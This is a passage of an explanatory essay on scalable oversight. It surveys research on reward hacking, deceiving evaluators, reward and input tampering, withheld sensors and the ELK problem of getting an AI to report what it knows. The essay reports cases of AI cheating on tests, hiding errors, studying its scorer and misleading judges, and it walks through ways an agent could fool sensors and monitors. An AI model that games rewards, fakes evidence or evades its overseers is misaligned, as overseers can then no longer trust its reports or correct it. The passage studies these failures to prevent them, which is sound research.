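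The estimates differ by a factor of more than 23, even though the model's behaviour is the same in both. METR calculates a horizon by fitting a curve to results on tasks of different lengths, so changing the verdict on a limited number of long tasks can move the estimate a lot. The gap therefore doesn't mean that the model cheated in most of its runs, but anyone who relied on the higher figure would badly overestimate how much useful work the model can do.

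A model can cheat in this way without wanting high scores for their own sake. If its training rewarded passing tests and some tests had loopholes, it may simply have learned to use loopholes, much as Shah's agent learned to make pictures of diamonds. In August, METR reported that the OpenAI agents involved in the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, seemed to want mainly to understand how their evaluation's scorer worked. Those agents are closer to the boy who studies his mother's ratings, and they are some evidence against Turner's expectation that grader-optimisers wouldn't arise. The evidence isn't conclusive, because an agent may study a scorer only to find out what its task requires, and METR had to infer the agents' motives from their behaviour and recorded reasoning.

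## How can an AI change what the judge observes?

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. They showed people pairs of short video clips, asked which clip came closer to the goal, and trained a reward model on the answers. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the robot instead moved its hand between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be grasping the ball.

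The evaluators were judging a result rather than a plan, and the video showed the scene accurately. But from that angle, a hand in front of a ball looked like a hand around it. The robot didn't need to intend to fool anyone. Training reinforced hovering because it earned approval and was probably easier to learn than grasping. OpenAI then added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to see. It could do this because someone had noticed the problem and knew what the video left out.

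Language models can mislead a judge in similar ways. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which a language model edited a file without its simulated evaluator's knowledge, and the evaluator then believed a checklist was complete. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) cites OpenAI's safety report on its o1 model, according to which o1 sometimes knowingly gave false information or left out something important. Both cases involve models from 2024 or earlier, and neither shows how common such behaviour is in ordinary use. METR's two estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that cheating still matters in 2026, but they cover cheating in general, including the use of loopholes in tests, which isn't the same as altering the evidence.

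### A silenced alarm

Suppose an agent looks after a cold store, and the judge sees only the control panel. When an alarm lights up on the panel, the agent can repair the cooling unit or silence the alarm. A repair works 60% of the time, and a failed repair leaves the alarm on. Silencing the alarm makes the panel look normal 99% of the time but doesn't keep the food cold.

Let N be the judge's score for a normal panel and A the score for a lit alarm. The expected score is A + 0.6(N − A) for repairing and A + 0.99(N − A) for silencing, so silencing scores higher whenever the judge prefers a normal panel to an alarm, however slightly. A judge suspicious enough to prefer the alarm would no longer reward silencing, but would also score every successful repair lower than a lit alarm.

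The judge's trust may be justified at first. If the agent silences the alarm in 1% of cases and attempts a repair in the rest, about 98% of normal panels belong to a repaired unit, so someone who checked the panel before training would find it highly reliable. Training on the judge's scores then makes silencing more common. When the agent silences half of the alarms, only 38% of normal panels belong to a repaired unit, and when it silences 99%, only 0.6% do.

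### Rewarding what looks good

Lang, Foote and colleagues studied this problem with a mathematical model in which a judge compares two records of an agent's work. Different events could produce the same record, so the judge gives each possibility a probability and calculates the record's average value. The judge picks the first record with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βD)), where D is the first record's average minus the second's, and β measures how consistently the judge picks the record with the higher average. The judge's values are correct, so any error comes from missing information or wrong beliefs.

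Standard RLHF treats each of the judge's choices as a judgment of what actually happened. If the same events always produce the same record and the number of comparisons is unlimited, the agent learns to maximise *apparent value*, the average value that the judge would infer from the record.

A *policy* is an agent's rule for choosing actions. For each policy, let J be the average true value and J_obs the average apparent value. The *overestimation error* of a course of events is the amount by which its apparent value exceeds its true value, or zero if it doesn't. The *underestimation error* is the same in the other direction. Write E⁺ and E⁻ for their averages under a policy. Lang and colleagues then define two failures relative to a reference policy:

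- *deceptive inflation*: E⁺ is higher and J_obs is higher
- *overjustification*: E⁻ is lower and J is lower

Deceptive inflation makes the judge overrate the AI's work. Overjustification gives the judge a more accurate picture, but takes too much away from the work itself. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving they did last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

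Their main theorem compares the policy that looks best with the one that is best. If neither policy is best on both measures, the one that looks best must show at least one of the two failures. This is because J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻ for any policy. The policy that looks best has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the other, so its J_obs − J is larger. Its E⁺ must then be higher, which is deceptive inflation, or its E⁻ must be lower, which is overjustification, or both.

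The theorem doesn't depend on what the agent intends, despite the word "deceptive". It also doesn't say how large either failure will be.

### Hiding an error message

In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a package that lets programs use the graphics card for computing. The judge reads only a log. Installing the drivers earns 1 point and a working CUDA installation adds 10. A failed attempt loses 5 points, or 6 if the agent has hidden the error message.

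A successful CUDA installation always produces a message in the log. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the agent may have stopped after installing the drivers, or it may have tried to install CUDA, failed and hidden the error. The judge's *suspicion* is the probability, given such a log, that the agent hid a failure. The table shows two cases.

| Policy | True value (50% chance of success) | Apparent value (50% suspicion) | True value (10% chance of success) | Apparent value (90% suspicion) |
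|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA openly | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install CUDA, hiding errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, the agent should install CUDA openly, but hiding errors looks better to the judge. An open failure scores 1 − 5 = −4. A silent log scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2, because the judge thinks the agent may have stopped. Hiding errors scores higher unless the judge's suspicion rises above five in six.

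In the second case, CUDA will probably fail to install, so the agent should stop after the drivers. But a judge with 90% suspicion gives the resulting silent log a very low score. The agent scores higher by openly attempting the installation, because an error message would show that it isn't hiding anything. The judge's high suspicion therefore causes overjustification.

In a second example, no level of suspicion from the judge produces the right behaviour. An agent installs the Python programming language and should then install NumPy, a mathematics package, with a setting that logs only errors. The log is then silent if the installation succeeds, but also if the agent never tries, so skipping the installation looks better than an attempt that might fail. The agent can also print a long log that proves success, but the judge doesn't want to read it. If the installation has a 50% chance of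 success and the long log carries a 1-point penalty, the agent skips the installation when the judge believes that more than 30% of silent logs mean success, and prints the long log otherwise.

These examples keep the judge's beliefs fixed while the agent learns. A judge who reasoned perfectly and knew the agent's exact policy would score it correctly on average, even without observations, but Lang and colleagues call that case unrealistic. The examples also leave out agents that report on their own results, such as an AI that manages someone's savings and falsely tells them the savings are growing.

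### When feedback still contains the true values

If developers know what the judge believes happened, they can interpret each score as a rating of that rather than of what actually happened. Lang and colleagues prove that this recovers the true values, up to a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best, unless a different set of values would have produced the same feedback.

In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same message whether or not the agent was hiding errors, so the developers can infer only the average value of the two kinds of success from the feedback. If the judge thinks each kind is equally likely, values of 11 and 11 fit the feedback, but so do 1,011 for success while hiding errors and −989 for success without hiding them. An agent trained on the second pair would hide errors, even though the developers had modelled the judge's beliefs correctly.

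The NumPy example doesn't have this problem. The value of a sequence of events is the sum of the values of its parts, and the unambiguous logs give enough of those values to work out the value of stopping after Python. Combined with the score for a silent log, that gives the value of a quiet success.

Lang and colleagues tested both methods in simulations of four such cases. Standard RLHF never found the best policy, while the version that modelled the judge's beliefs found it in three. In one of those three, the theory had predicted that the feedback would be ambiguous, and Lang and colleagues attributed the success to luck. The simulations used a few states and a synthetic judge whose beliefs were known exactly. Small errors in the assumed beliefs are guaranteed to cause only small errors in the recovered values, but only if the feedback is unambiguous.

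People also don't assign a probability to every possible sequence of events. Lang and Forré therefore describe beliefs in terms of *features*, such as whether a program is valid or contains a security flaw. Each feature has a value to the judge. The judge's score is the sum of these values, each weighted by how strongly the judge believes the feature is present.

One of their examples concerns a judge who reviews code and misses a security flaw. Suppose, using invented scores, that the judge gives a valid program 2 points because they don't notice its flaw. If they never notice flaws, their scores contain no information about how bad flaws are, and a learner could even conclude that flaws are good. But if the judge notices the flaw in a second valid program and gives it −8, the learner can infer that a flaw is worth −10. A learner who knows that the first program also has a flaw can then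 correct its score from 2 to −8.

So the judge can miss some flaws and still provide enough information. In general, the information is enough if the features of every possible course of events are a linear combination of the features the judge believed were present in the examples. This is much weaker than requiring the judge never to make mistakes, but a harm the judge never recognises in any example can still remain a blind spot.

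The method instead requires the learner to know which features are really present and which ones the judge believes are present. It also assumes that the value of an outcome is a simple weighted sum of its features. Lang and Forré suggest using the internal activations of a very capable AI model to represent the features. The model would read the full record to find out what happened. To imitate the judge, developers could prompt the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version of it. Lang and Forré call this imitation the most speculative part of the proposal, and they don't test it.

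The proposal is simpler when the judge would understand the information they are missing. Developers would train the reward model only on what the judge saw, then use it to score the full record. In the mailing-group case, a reward model that had learned from other examples that people object to sharing information with outsiders might mark down the leak when given the membership list. Experiments would need to test whether the model applies what it learned to this new case.

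### Tampering with the reward or with its inputs

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) imagined a *delusion box*, which lets an agent change its inputs however it likes. They considered four idealised agents, which seek reward, a goal, accurate predictions or knowledge. According to LessWrong's *delusion box* page, the reward-seeking agent cares only about its inputs, so it would make them show the maximum reward regardless of what happened in the world.

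*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of tampering. *Reward function tampering* interferes with the program that calculates the reward, or with the feedback that trains it. *Input tampering* interferes with the information the program receives. In the cold store, editing the judge's scoring rules would be reward function tampering, and silencing the alarm would be input tampering.

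They analyse both with diagrams in which arrows lead from causes to effects. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a path of arrows runs from one of its actions, through that thing, to its reward. In the cold store, one path runs from the agent's action through the cooling unit and the panel to the score. Another bypasses the unit and runs through the alarm's wiring, so the agent may have an incentive to tamper with the wiring, though the path doesn't prove that it does. If the diagram had no such path, it would prove that the agent has no incentive to tamper.

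In one example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants diamonds, but the reward program initially rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. If the agent visits the user, the program is corrected, but the agent can also change the rewards itself by stepping on certain tiles. An agent that maximises whatever reward it receives will make both rocks and diamonds earn reward, then push both into the goal area.

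One remedy is to have the agent evaluate all its future plans with its current reward program, so that it gains nothing by installing one that gives higher rewards. But if the agent foresees that a correction would change its later behaviour, it will avoid the user and go on collecting rocks. A second version plans as if it would always follow its current program. It has no reason to avoid or seek a correction, so it passes the user on its way, gets corrected and collects diamonds.

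This doesn't help against input tampering. In the second example, the agent's reward depends on how many diamonds its camera shows in the goal area. The agent tapes pictures of diamonds over the camera and walks to the goal area. Its current reward program rewards the pictures as if they were real diamonds, so the agent doesn't need to change the program. The robot hand is a similar case, since the camera worked normally but the picture no longer showed whether the hand was holding the ball.

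One of the two remedies Everitt and colleagues discuss for input tampering is a reward program that looks at the agent's whole history, including the moment when it picked up the pictures. They show that a suitable program exists whenever some fixed series of choices reliably completes the task, since the program could reward only those choices. But they acknowledge that anyone who could write that program could usually just tell the agent what to do.

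The other remedy bases the reward on what the agent believes about the world instead of what its camera shows. An agent that has taped pictures of diamonds to its camera may well know that they aren't real diamonds. For this to work, the reward program has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, and the agent has to keep track of the real diamonds. An agent trained only to predict its observations has no reason to track them unless a later observation could reveal where they are.

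Giving the judge separate sensors can make the problem worse. An agent that shares a camera with its judge has some reason to keep the view clear, because it needs to see where it is going. If the judge has its own camera, the agent can block it without losing its own view.

This theory describes agents that try to maximise the reward they observe and are capable enough to find ways to tamper with it. Turner and Shah's dispute was partly about whether training produces such agents. But the robot hand learned its trick by trial and error, so developers can't rule out misleading observations just by showing that an AI isn't trying to maximise observed reward.

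### More sensors and withheld sensors

One remedy is to show the judge more. In the cold store, an inspector could open the cooling unit after a random sample of jobs. Suppose a normal panel or a working unit scores 1, a visible fault 0 and a hidden fault −10. Checking 4% of the jobs is then enough to make repairing score higher than silencing. If a hidden fault scores 0 instead, the inspector has to check about 40%. Lang and colleagues similarly suggest combining some judgements based on full observations, which take more resources, with others based on partial observations. Showing the judge more works only if somebody can carry out the full inspection and knows where to look.

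*Withheld sensors* don't affect an agent's score, so the agent has no reason to fool them. *Some Hacky ELK Ideas* discusses them using the example of a vault that contains a diamond. One AI plans how to keep the diamond visible on the cameras, and another predicts what all the sensors will show. The planner's goal depends on only some of the sensors, and the rest are withheld. Before anyone carries out a plan, people compare the predicted readings from the two groups. If the sensors in the planner's goal show a diamond and the withheld ones show an empty vault, the plan probably involves tampering.

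The planner gains nothing by fooling the withheld sensors, so it will avoid doing so if this takes effort it could use elsewhere. It might still fool them by accident. Commenters on the essay pointed out that a screen placed far from two neighbouring cameras would block both views. They also expected this problem to grow with the number of cameras that count towards the planner's goal. Suppose faking one camera's picture takes 1 unit of effort and making a counterfeit diamond takes 5. If three cameras count towards the goal, the planner fakes each picture separately because that takes only 3 units, and a withheld camera reveals the trick. If ten cameras count, faking the pictures would take 10 units, so the planner makes the counterfeit, which also fools the withheld camera. A withheld sensor of a different kind, such as a chemical test, would then be more useful than an eleventh camera.

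Withheld sensors also become less reliable as developers reuse them. If they detect tampering and the developers train a new planner, the next planner may pass because it is honest or because it fools all the sensors. Suppose the developers think their training method is equally likely to be good or bad, with these results:

| Planner produced | Good method | Bad method |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 80% | 5% |
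| Fools only the sensors it aims at | 18% | 85% |
| Fools all sensors | 2% | 10% |

If the first planner passes the check, it has an 88% chance of being honest. If a planner passes after one earlier planner has failed, the chance is 68%. After two failures it is 46%, and after five it is 33%, because each failure makes it more likely that the method is bad. These figures assume that the developers start over with the same method after each failure. Adjusting a single planner until the mismatch disappears would probably be worse, because the developers would be selecting for plans that also fool the withheld sensors.

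The essay's author agreed in the comments that the check can really be used only once, and that it reveals a failure without fixing it. One commenter thought it could be useful several times, though it would carry less weight each time, especially if the developers tried a completely different approach after each failure. Another replied that a team planning to reuse the check would probably fool itself, and that it should start over after a failure.

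A thief from outside poses a different problem, because the thief wants to fool people and so has a reason to fake every sensor. If the thief doesn't know about a tiny flaw in the diamond, people can look for it in pictures taken before and after the suspected theft. But a thief with perfect knowledge of the diamond could make all later readings identical to those of an undisturbed vault. The AI that predicts the readings might still predict the theft, because it detects warning signs that people miss. But it might never determine whether the diamond is gone, since the readings it has to predict are the same either way.

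## Why is it hard to train an AI to report what it knows?

To predict what a camera will show after a thief swaps a diamond for a copy, an AI usually has to take the swap into account. Its calculations then contain the fact that would change the judge's mind, even though that fact never appears on screen, and the judge could ask for it. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how developers could train an AI to answer such questions with what it knows. People usually call this problem ELK.

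### The vault and two kinds of reporter

The vault in the discussion of withheld sensors comes from this paper. The vault protects a diamond with many sensors and machines that people don't know how to operate, so an AI operates them. A *predictor* takes the camera's recent pictures and a possible series of actions, and predicts the video the camera would record if the AI took those actions. People rate some of these predicted videos, a value model learns to imitate their ratings, and the AI carries out the actions whose video scores highest. Many of the plans are too complicated for people to follow, so they rate the plans by the video. A plan that replaces the diamond with a good copy scores as well as one that protects it.

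Christiano and colleagues add a *reporter*, a second output of the same network. It uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People can train it only on cases they understand. They could label the right answers while a weak AI runs the vault, since any tampering would be clumsy enough for everyone to notice. They would then hope the reporter also answers correctly when a stronger AI does something they can't follow.

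Two different kinds of reporter would pass this training. An *honest reporter*, which the paper calls a direct translator, translates what the predictor has worked out into terms people understand. An *evaluation simulator*, or human simulator, answers with what it predicts a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions. The table shows how each would answer the question "Is the diamond in the room?"

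| What happens | People's label | Honest reporter | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | yes | yes | yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | no | no | no |
| A thief tapes a crooked photo over the lens and takes the diamond | no | no | no |
| A thief takes the diamond and fakes the video perfectly | no reliable label | no | yes |

The labels cover only the first three rows, where the reporters give the same answers, so no score based on them can rank the honest one higher. Labelling errors put the honest reporter at a disadvantage. If people mislabel 20 of 10,000 cases, the honest reporter matches 9,980 labels, while a perfect evaluation simulator copies the errors and matches all 10,000.

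To compare the reporters in more detail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the people both reason with a *Bayes net*, a network of variables linked by probabilities. The predictor might have a variable for every point in space that records what is there. People might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in the robber's bag". The honest reporter finds the diamond among the predictor's points and converts its position into one of those values. The evaluation simulator takes only the actions and the video from the predictor's variables and runs the people's network on them.

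The paper presents the research as a game. A *builder* proposes a training method, and a *breaker* describes a possible case in which the method produces a reporter that gives a clearly false answer even though the predictor has the information to do better. The method also can't take much more computation than training the AI without a reporter.

Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible that a reporter trained only on easy questions would turn out honest, but they wanted a method that would work however the AI's reasoning developed. This standard is demanding because a single counterexample, even an unlikely one, defeats a method. Christiano put the chance that such a method exists at perhaps 50%.

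### Better-informed evaluators

One way to tell the two reporters apart is to label cases that would fool someone watching the video. A person could operate the vault by hand, tamper with the camera and label the result. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and exploits number 9. A viewer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them and concludes that nobody has tampered with the camera. A reporter that simulates this viewer gives the same wrong answer, while an honest reporter says that the camera was tampered with.

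But training could produce a reporter that simulates a more thorough viewer, who checks all 100 weaknesses. This reporter would do as well as the honest one on every case an operator could devise. It would still miss an attack that relies on unknown physics, such as a harmless-looking pattern of activity that corrupts the computer's memory.

AI assistants might help people learn that physics by running experiments and explaining the results. The operator could then use the new knowledge to devise and label more difficult attacks. Christiano and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that developers can make such assistants honest and competent. Their counterexample is that training the assistants could take much more compute than training the predictor, because the assistants have to produce knowledge that people can follow, while the predictor is rewarded for whatever predicts well,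 even if nobody can explain why it works. For example, a network that predicts how proteins fold may need much less compute to train than one that can also explain the folding.

If the assistants can't explain everything the predictor has learned within the budget, training may produce a reporter that simulates the best-informed people the budget allows. Those people's labels wouldn't expose it, because its answers would match them. Better-informed evaluators still reduce the number of attacks that such a reporter would miss, and they might be enough if the predictor knows little more than they do.

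### Penalties on the reporter

Developers could also penalise features that an evaluation simulator is more likely to have than an honest reporter, such as complexity. To simulate people's beliefs, a reporter needs a model of how they interpret everything they see, while an honest reporter only needs a way to translate what the AI knows into terms people understand.

Suppose the simulation needs 10 million parameters and the dictionary for a small predictor needs one million, so a penalty on parameters favours honesty. The simulation stays the same size as the predictor grows, because it depends only on how people think. But a larger predictor may need a much larger dictionary. If it represents the world as atoms or fields, even counting the people in a room could require a long translation. Once the dictionary exceeds 10 million parameters, the same penalty favours the evaluation simulator.

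A penalty on computing time has a similar weakness, but Christiano and colleagues found it more promising. An honest reporter can reuse reasoning the predictor has already done, while an evaluation simulator has to work through the people's Bayes net for every question. The penalty helps only if the training questions are hard enough to slow the simulation down, and nobody had shown how to guarantee that.

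Another idea is to penalise a reporter for relying on the late stages of the predictor's calculation. Suppose the predictor works through events in order, so it establishes that the thief has taken the diamond before it establishes whether the fake screen in front of the camera will rip and reveal the theft. An honest reporter can answer once the predictor has calculated the theft, but an evaluation simulator also needs the later stages, because what people will believe depends on whether the screen rips.

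The counterexample is a thief who first tampers with the camera feed, then takes the diamond only if nobody will be able to tell. Once the feed has been tampered with, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether the thief will take it is still undecided. A reporter could therefore save time by answering "yes" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond will be safe or that people will think so. If this shortcut ever helps in training, the penalty rewards the behaviour it was meant to prevent.

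### What the 2022 prize produced

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited the public to propose training methods in January and February 2022. According to its *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 in total, through 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. A proposal could win a prize by getting past the counterexamples ARC had listed so far. ARC then described a further counterexample to each main family of winning proposals, so winning a prize didn't mean solving the problem. Most entrants had explored approaches that ARC had also considered. The table shows four of the winning families.

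| Proposal | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| Reward answers that help a second AI with some task | The reporter hides useful information in its answers to questions that people can't check |
| Penalise answers that change a lot when the world changes a little | A tiny change in the predictor's internal state may represent a large change in the world |
| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it | The most compact version may keep only what a person would believe |
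| Train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors | A stronger predictor may add an entirely new way of predicting, which is easier to pair with an evaluation simulator |

A penalty on sudden changes in a reporter's answers is meant to favor the honest reporter over the evaluation simulator. Imagine a series of thefts in which the thief puts up a screen in front of the camera faster each time, taking one second, then half a second, then a quarter. By the tenth theft, the screen goes up between two frames, so the camera doesn't record the movement. The honest reporter gives almost the same answers about the ninth and tenth thefts, because almost the same thing happened in both. The evaluation simulator says that the diamond is gone in the first nine but safe in the tenth.

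A penalty on such jumps in a reporter's answers needs a measure of how much the world has changed. The obvious measure is how much the predictor's internal state has changed, but a small change in that state might represent a large change in the world. For example, if the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, adding the word "not" barely changes a sentence but can reverse its meaning. An honest reporter's answers would then jump too, and the penalty would apply to them.

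Some of the counterexamples depend on additional pessimistic assumptions. For example, ARC wasn't sure that a predictor's state could feasibly be compressed in the dishonest way, and expected that in practice the best compression would mix honest translation with simulation.

### Asking for a better evaluator

Some entrants proposed training a model on answers from increasingly careful evaluators, with a label on each answer identifying its evaluator. Developers would then ask the model how a far more careful evaluator than any of these would answer. ARC objected that the model might just learn which answers go with each label in its training data. It could then behave badly when given a label that the data could never have contained.

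In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tried a similar idea on a small scale. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. Each prompt stated how suggestible the evaluator was, and more suggestible evaluators gave a higher reward for agreeing with a wrong answer. When prompts after training described an evaluator less suggestible than any the model had encountered, the model's rate of wrongly approving answers averaged 21.6%, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without these descriptions. Three of the nine training runs did not produce the improvement.

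This task was much easier than ARC's. In the basic reward formula, correctly rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point, and agreeing with it earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points, depending on the evaluator. Less suggestible evaluators so gave more points for the right answer during training, and the model only had to continue the pattern. In the vault, evaluators can't reward a reporter during training for revealing tampering that none of them can detect.

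Harris and colleagues also trained a Llama model on politically slanted articles with labels describing the slant, then asked it for unbiased ones. Its responses were even-handed 65% of the time, compared with 50% without the labels. The original model, which had never seen the slanted articles, reached 82% with the same request. The labels limited the damage from bad training data, but the experiment doesn't show that they brought out knowledge the evaluators lacked.

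### When the AI's concepts have no counterpart

An honest reporter must translate "the diamond is in the room" into the predictor's terms. An *ontology* is the set of basic concepts someone uses to describe the world. In an *ontology mismatch*, the AI's concepts don't correspond neatly to the judge's, and some of the judge's concepts may have no counterpart.

Christiano and colleagues came to this problem while considering another way to inform the evaluators, in which developers would search for the Bayes net that best predicts the videos and let people reason with it directly. But the best network might contain no variable for a diamond or a robber. People could then use it to predict the next video and still not know how to answer their own question.

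An AI may think in different concepts from people. In a simple example from physics, people think about solid objects and the AI thinks about atoms. Christiano and colleagues expected differences in practice to be less tidy. They also imagined an AI that forecasts events from unfamiliar principles of sociology, without considering what individuals believe or want. They worried most about a messy mixture of concepts that people might not recognise as concepts. They couldn't say whether finding the right translation between the AI's concepts and people's made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

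The problem is limited to questions with clear answers. Suppose somebody secretly replaces a chair with an identical one. An AI may represent the chair as a pattern of constantly changing fields, but it would still be wrong to say the same chair has been there all along. People would assume the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it, but it looks the same because somebody chose a matching replacement.

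Their example of miasma is less clear-cut. People who believe that bad air, or miasma, causes flu might ask an AI whether there was miasma at a party where ten guests fell ill. An AI that knows about viruses doesn't use this concept. Christiano and colleagues would want it to say yes if the guests had caught the flu, because infection causes the pattern of illness that these people attribute to miasma. If somebody had poisoned the guests, the AI should say no, even though the pattern looked the same.

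Charlie Steiner questioned this restriction in the discussion under *ARC's first technical report*, the forum post that announced the paper. He accepted relying on people for judgements they are competent to make, but he didn't want to assume that they are competent until something goes wrong. Whether something counts as the same diamond depends partly on how people think about diamonds, and an AI that searches hard for high-scoring plans might find the cases where this matters. Another participant replied that an exact definition of a clear question could wait, since existing methods already failed in cases where nobody would dispute the answer.

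### The weather reporter

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) set aside ontology mismatch and ask what training on feedback can guarantee when the AI and the people share all their concepts. They use *causal influence diagrams*, which Everitt and colleagues also used to study reward tampering. Circles stand for facts about the world, squares for an agent's decisions and diamonds for the reward. An arrow into a decision means the agent has that information when it decides.

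Their main example is an AI that reads weather reports and answers questions about them. The diagram has these parts:

- Y, whether the sun was shining, which nobody measured
- M₁, M₂ and M₃, the reported temperature, rainfall and wind speed
- Q, the question
- D, the AI's answer
- U, the reward for the answer

Sunshine affects the measurements, so an arrow runs from Y to them. Arrows also run from the measurements and the question to D, so the AI can use the measurements to guess whether the sun was shining. The developers can check an answer about the temperature against the report, but not one about sunshine, so no arrow runs from Y to U.

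Let o be everything the AI observes, including the question. P* gives the true probabilities and P_A the AI's own. For a question about Y, Friedl and colleagues define two properties of an answer D = y:

- it is *truthful* if Y = y
- it is *honest* if P_A(Y = y | o) ≥ P_A(Y = y′ | o) for every other possible answer y′

An honest answer is the AI's best guess, whether or not it is right. A football referee who relies on a linesman with 99% accuracy is honest but wrong when he repeats one of the linesman's rare mistakes. So is a referee who overrules a correct call because he mistakenly believes his linesmen have taken bribes.

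If an agent is capable enough and observes enough to determine the answer, its honest answer is also the true one. Developers could therefore encourage honesty by rewarding correct answers, if they could always check the truth. The two main theorems cover cases where the evaluator can't always tell whether an answer is correct.

### An evaluator with learnable mistakes

Let E be the answer the evaluator believes is right. The AI gets a reward of 1 if its answer D equals E, and 0 otherwise. Training covers a set S of probability distributions over situations. An agent is *robustly capable* on S if its answers earn the highest possible expected reward under every distribution in S.

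The evaluator makes a *learnable mistake* if, for some distribution in S and some question about a variable Y,

argmax_y P*(E = y | o) ≠ argmax_y P*(Y = y | o)

Here argmax_y is the most probable value of y. Given what the agent observes, the left side is the best guess about what the evaluator will believe, and the right side is the best guess about the truth. The theorem is that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes on S, every agent that is robustly capable on S is an evaluation simulator.

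Suppose the evaluator reads only the temperature and rainfall, while the AI also reads the wind speed. The sun shines on 80% of warm, dry days, so the evaluator believes that all of them are sunny. But the sun shines on only 30% of the warm, dry days that are also windy. When someone asks the AI about one of these windy days, the evaluator gives the full reward for "sunny" and nothing for "no sun", which is the AI's honest answer.

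The proof follows the same reasoning. The reward depends only on whether the answer matches E, so the answer that earns the most reward is always the best guess about E. When that differs from the best guess about Y, an agent has to answer dishonestly to earn the maximum reward. This can happen even when the evaluator makes the best use of what it sees, as in the example, because the AI sees more.

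Random mistakes don't have this effect if they are rare enough. Suppose an evaluator knows the truth but records the opposite answer 10% of the time, and the AI is 70% sure that there was no sun. The evaluator then records "no sun" with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, so the honest answer still has the higher expected reward.

### An evaluator that is right throughout training

The other theorem covers the more favourable case in which the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. In symbols, the two best guesses agree for every distribution in S but differ for some distribution σ ∉ S. In the weather example, the training reports might include no warm, dry days with strong wind.

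Consider two goals that an agent might learn:

- U_truth = 1 if D is the most probable value of Y given o, and 0 otherwise
- U_eval = 1 if D = E, and 0 otherwise

On S, the same answers are best for both goals, so an honest agent and an evaluation simulator, which pursues U_eval everywhere, both perform perfectly in training. Their answers differ on σ, where the honest agent answers "no sun" on a windy day and the evaluation simulator answers "sunny".

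Friedl and colleagues call a training strategy *indifferent* between two agents if, as far as the developers know, it may produce either. The theorem is that a strategy that is indifferent between all agents that are robustly capable on S may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

This last step relies mostly on the assumption of indifference. If training may produce any agent with perfect results, and an evaluation simulator has perfect results, then training may produce an evaluation simulator. The theorem is useful because it shows exactly what a proposed solution has to change. Adding more correct labels from the same situations won't help, no matter how many are added.

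### What the theorems leave open

Despite the paper's title, neither theorem shows that honest agents are impossible. When the evaluator is right throughout training, the strategy may produce an honest agent. The theorem shows that this isn't guaranteed, but does not establish how likely it is. When the evaluator makes learnable mistakes, an honest agent can still exist, but it earns less than the maximum reward. Training that stops short of that maximum could still produce one.

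According to the paper's abstract, no strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour can produce an honest agent with certainty. The theorem requires the strategy to be indifferent, which isn't quite the same as depending only on behaviour. Developers may base all their feedback on behaviour and still use a learning process that favours some agents over others. If they had good reason to believe that it always favoured honest ones, their strategy would not be indifferent and the theorem would not apply.

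Some evidence suggests that learning biases can help. Harris and colleagues cite studies in which neural networks learned simpler patterns first, and others in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels avoided some of the weaker model's errors but copied others. But in ARC's counterexample to the complexity penalty, a preference for simplicity favours the evaluation simulator.

Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent's model of the world contains the same variables as the true one, and that every question refers unambiguously to one of them. Otherwise, a question may not correspond to anything in the agent's model, which makes it difficult even to define an honest answer. The theorem about learnable mistakes also assumes that the agent's answer affects nothing in the environment that matters to its reward, so it doesn't directly cover a reporter whose warning sends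 a guard to check the vault.

Feedback could also use more than the agent's answers. ARC's penalties on complexity and computing time were early attempts at this, since they depend on how a reporter works as well as on its answers. Friedl and colleagues suggest that future research could base feedback on interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal calculations. If developers could identify the AI's belief about the sunshine this way, they could reward answers that match it, even on days when nobody could check the sky.

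## How well can a model's hidden knowledge be read out today?

Before developers can reward an AI for reporting its own beliefs, they need a way to find out what those beliefs are. Researchers have looked for them in the model's *activations*, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next, and in the pattern of its answers and decisions. They have nearly always used questions they could answer themselves, because they needed the right answers to score the results.

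### Faked measurements

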